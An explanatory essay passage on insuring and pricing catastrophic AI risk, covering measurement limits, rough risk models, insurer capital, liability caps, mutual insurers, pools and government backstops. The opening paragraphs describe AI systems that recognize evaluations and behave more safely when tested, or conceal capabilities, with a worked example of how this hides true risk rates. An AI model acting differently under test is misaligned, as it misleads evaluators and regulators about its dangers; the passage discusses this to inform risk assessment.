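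Measurement is also harder because an AI system, unlike a roof, may behave differently when it is being tested. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues raised the concern that AI systems may recognize when they are being evaluated. Carpenter and colleagues add that testing can't fully reveal the risks of a system that conceals what it can do.

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, but if it did behave differently, the error in the estimated risk could be large. For example, a model might take a dangerous action in 5% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of the evaluators' runs, they will see the action in about 0.6% of runs, less than an eighth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators more confident in their estimate without correcting the error.

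### What rough estimates can do

Terrorists also react to defenses, but modelers still built terrorism models. Trout reports that underwriters have great doubts about these models but think they are better than nothing. However, attack rates were always the weakest part of the models, and terrorism modelers can at least assume that next year's attackers will be about as capable as last year's.

A more convincing reply is that a rough model can help choose between safeguards. If a safeguard halves the chance of success at one stage of an attack, it halves the expected loss from that attack, whether the loss is $100 million or $10 billion. A modeler who has the overall rate wrong can still identify the best stage to intervene, as long as attackers don't switch to another route. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model helps even before it has any numbers, because it shows which steps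 an attacker can't avoid and where evidence is missing.

Comparing safeguards against different catastrophes is less reliable. Suppose one safeguard halves an expected cyber loss of $1 billion a year, and another removes 90% of an expected $200 million loss from engineered outbreaks. The first saves $500 million and the second $180 million. But if the modeler has underestimated the outbreak losses by a factor of ten, the second saves $1.8 billion. An error that large is quite possible, since two estimates for nuclear reactors differed by a factor of 50 even though engineers could test the reactors' parts.

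False precision could lead a regulator to ban a useful system because of one exaggerated story, or to allow a dangerous one because its estimated risk fell just under a limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of analysis, from naming the worst case to producing a family of risk curves that show how confident the modeler is at each size of harm. For most AI catastrophes, the curves would be so far apart that a worked-through scenario of the worst case would be about as useful and harder to misread.

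### Losses larger than insurers' capital

Even a perfect estimate would not let private insurers cover the largest losses. An event with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in losses has an expected loss of only $1 billion a year, but an insurer that promised to pay in full would need access to $1 trillion. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them an extra $50 billion a year, fifty times the expected loss.

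An insurer could charge much less by holding less capital, but then it couldn't pay the largest claims in full. With $10 billion of capital, it would pay out $10 billion and fail, whether it owed $50 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has little reason to charge for losses beyond its capital, and competition would push the price down to match. AI developers are in a similar position, since a court can't collect more than a company has.

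Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, they put direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. An AI disaster might also shrink insurers' capital just as claims arrive, because so much of the stock market's value depends on AI companies.

### Liability limits, pools and state backing

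| Proposal | Who would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | AI developers, through an insurer they own | Few members, with similar systems |
| Compulsory pool of insurers | Insurers, in return for developers' premiums | Higher premiums than a mutual |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Need the full amount in advance and a credible probability |
| Shared liability | Other developers, when the one responsible can't pay | Limited by the industry's total assets |
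| Cap on liability | Victims or taxpayers, above the cap | Less reason for developers to prevent larger losses |
| State backstop | Taxpayers, above the private cover | A subsidy if the state doesn't charge for it |

Trout proposes making a few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not buy this cover from insurance companies they own individually, because those would have no independent view of the risk. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few would sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At that price, an insurer would break even if it paid the full amount once every 10 to 17 years, so a large part of the premium is probably a charge for uncertainty. He expects nobody would voluntarily sell cover above $500 million. Governments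 would then press developers to form a mutual, or force insurers to form a pool.

The mandate would do little to compensate victims of the largest disasters, since $2 billion would cover only 2% of a $100 billion loss. Its main purpose is to create an institution with a financial reason to model the risk and inspect developers. Schwarcz and Wolff, the cyber insurance researchers, doubt that insurers could tell a safer AI company from a riskier one. Trout replies that insurers could still set premiums by the scale of a company's business and refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections.

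Trout prefers a mutual insurer because it would return profits to its members and could borrow their engineers. But it would have only a handful of members, whose systems may share flaws, so it could not spread risk as an insurer of thousands of houses does. If it insured the whole industry, it could also reduce its payments by resisting higher safety standards, because courts often judge negligence by what is normal in an industry. He therefore favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

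Legal scholars disagree about how much liability AI developers should face. A cap would make insurance cheaper and easier to find. Trout thinks a high cap would reduce developers' safety efforts only slightly, because beyond some point those efforts stop responding to larger penalties. The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead increase punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay in advance for disasters too large to be compensated in court. His approach would make developers harder to insure, but it is one of the few that could give them a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to sue.

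Trout and colleagues propose a government backstop for private AI insurance, modeled on American nuclear insurance. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. The arrangement has earned the government a modest profit. The terrorism program, by contrast, charges nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They suggest that a government backing AI losses could demand premiums and security measures in return, and could share summary results from its classified tests of AI models with insurers.

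A government that charged developers for its backing would still have to choose a rate. For $500 billion of cover, the expected cost is $500 million a year if the full loss occurs once in 1,000 years, and $10 billion a year if it occurs once in 50. Unlike an insurer, a government can survive setting the rate too low, because it can tax and borrow after the disaster. But if it charged $500 million a year when the expected cost was $10 billion, developers would pay only a twentieth of the cost of the risk they created.
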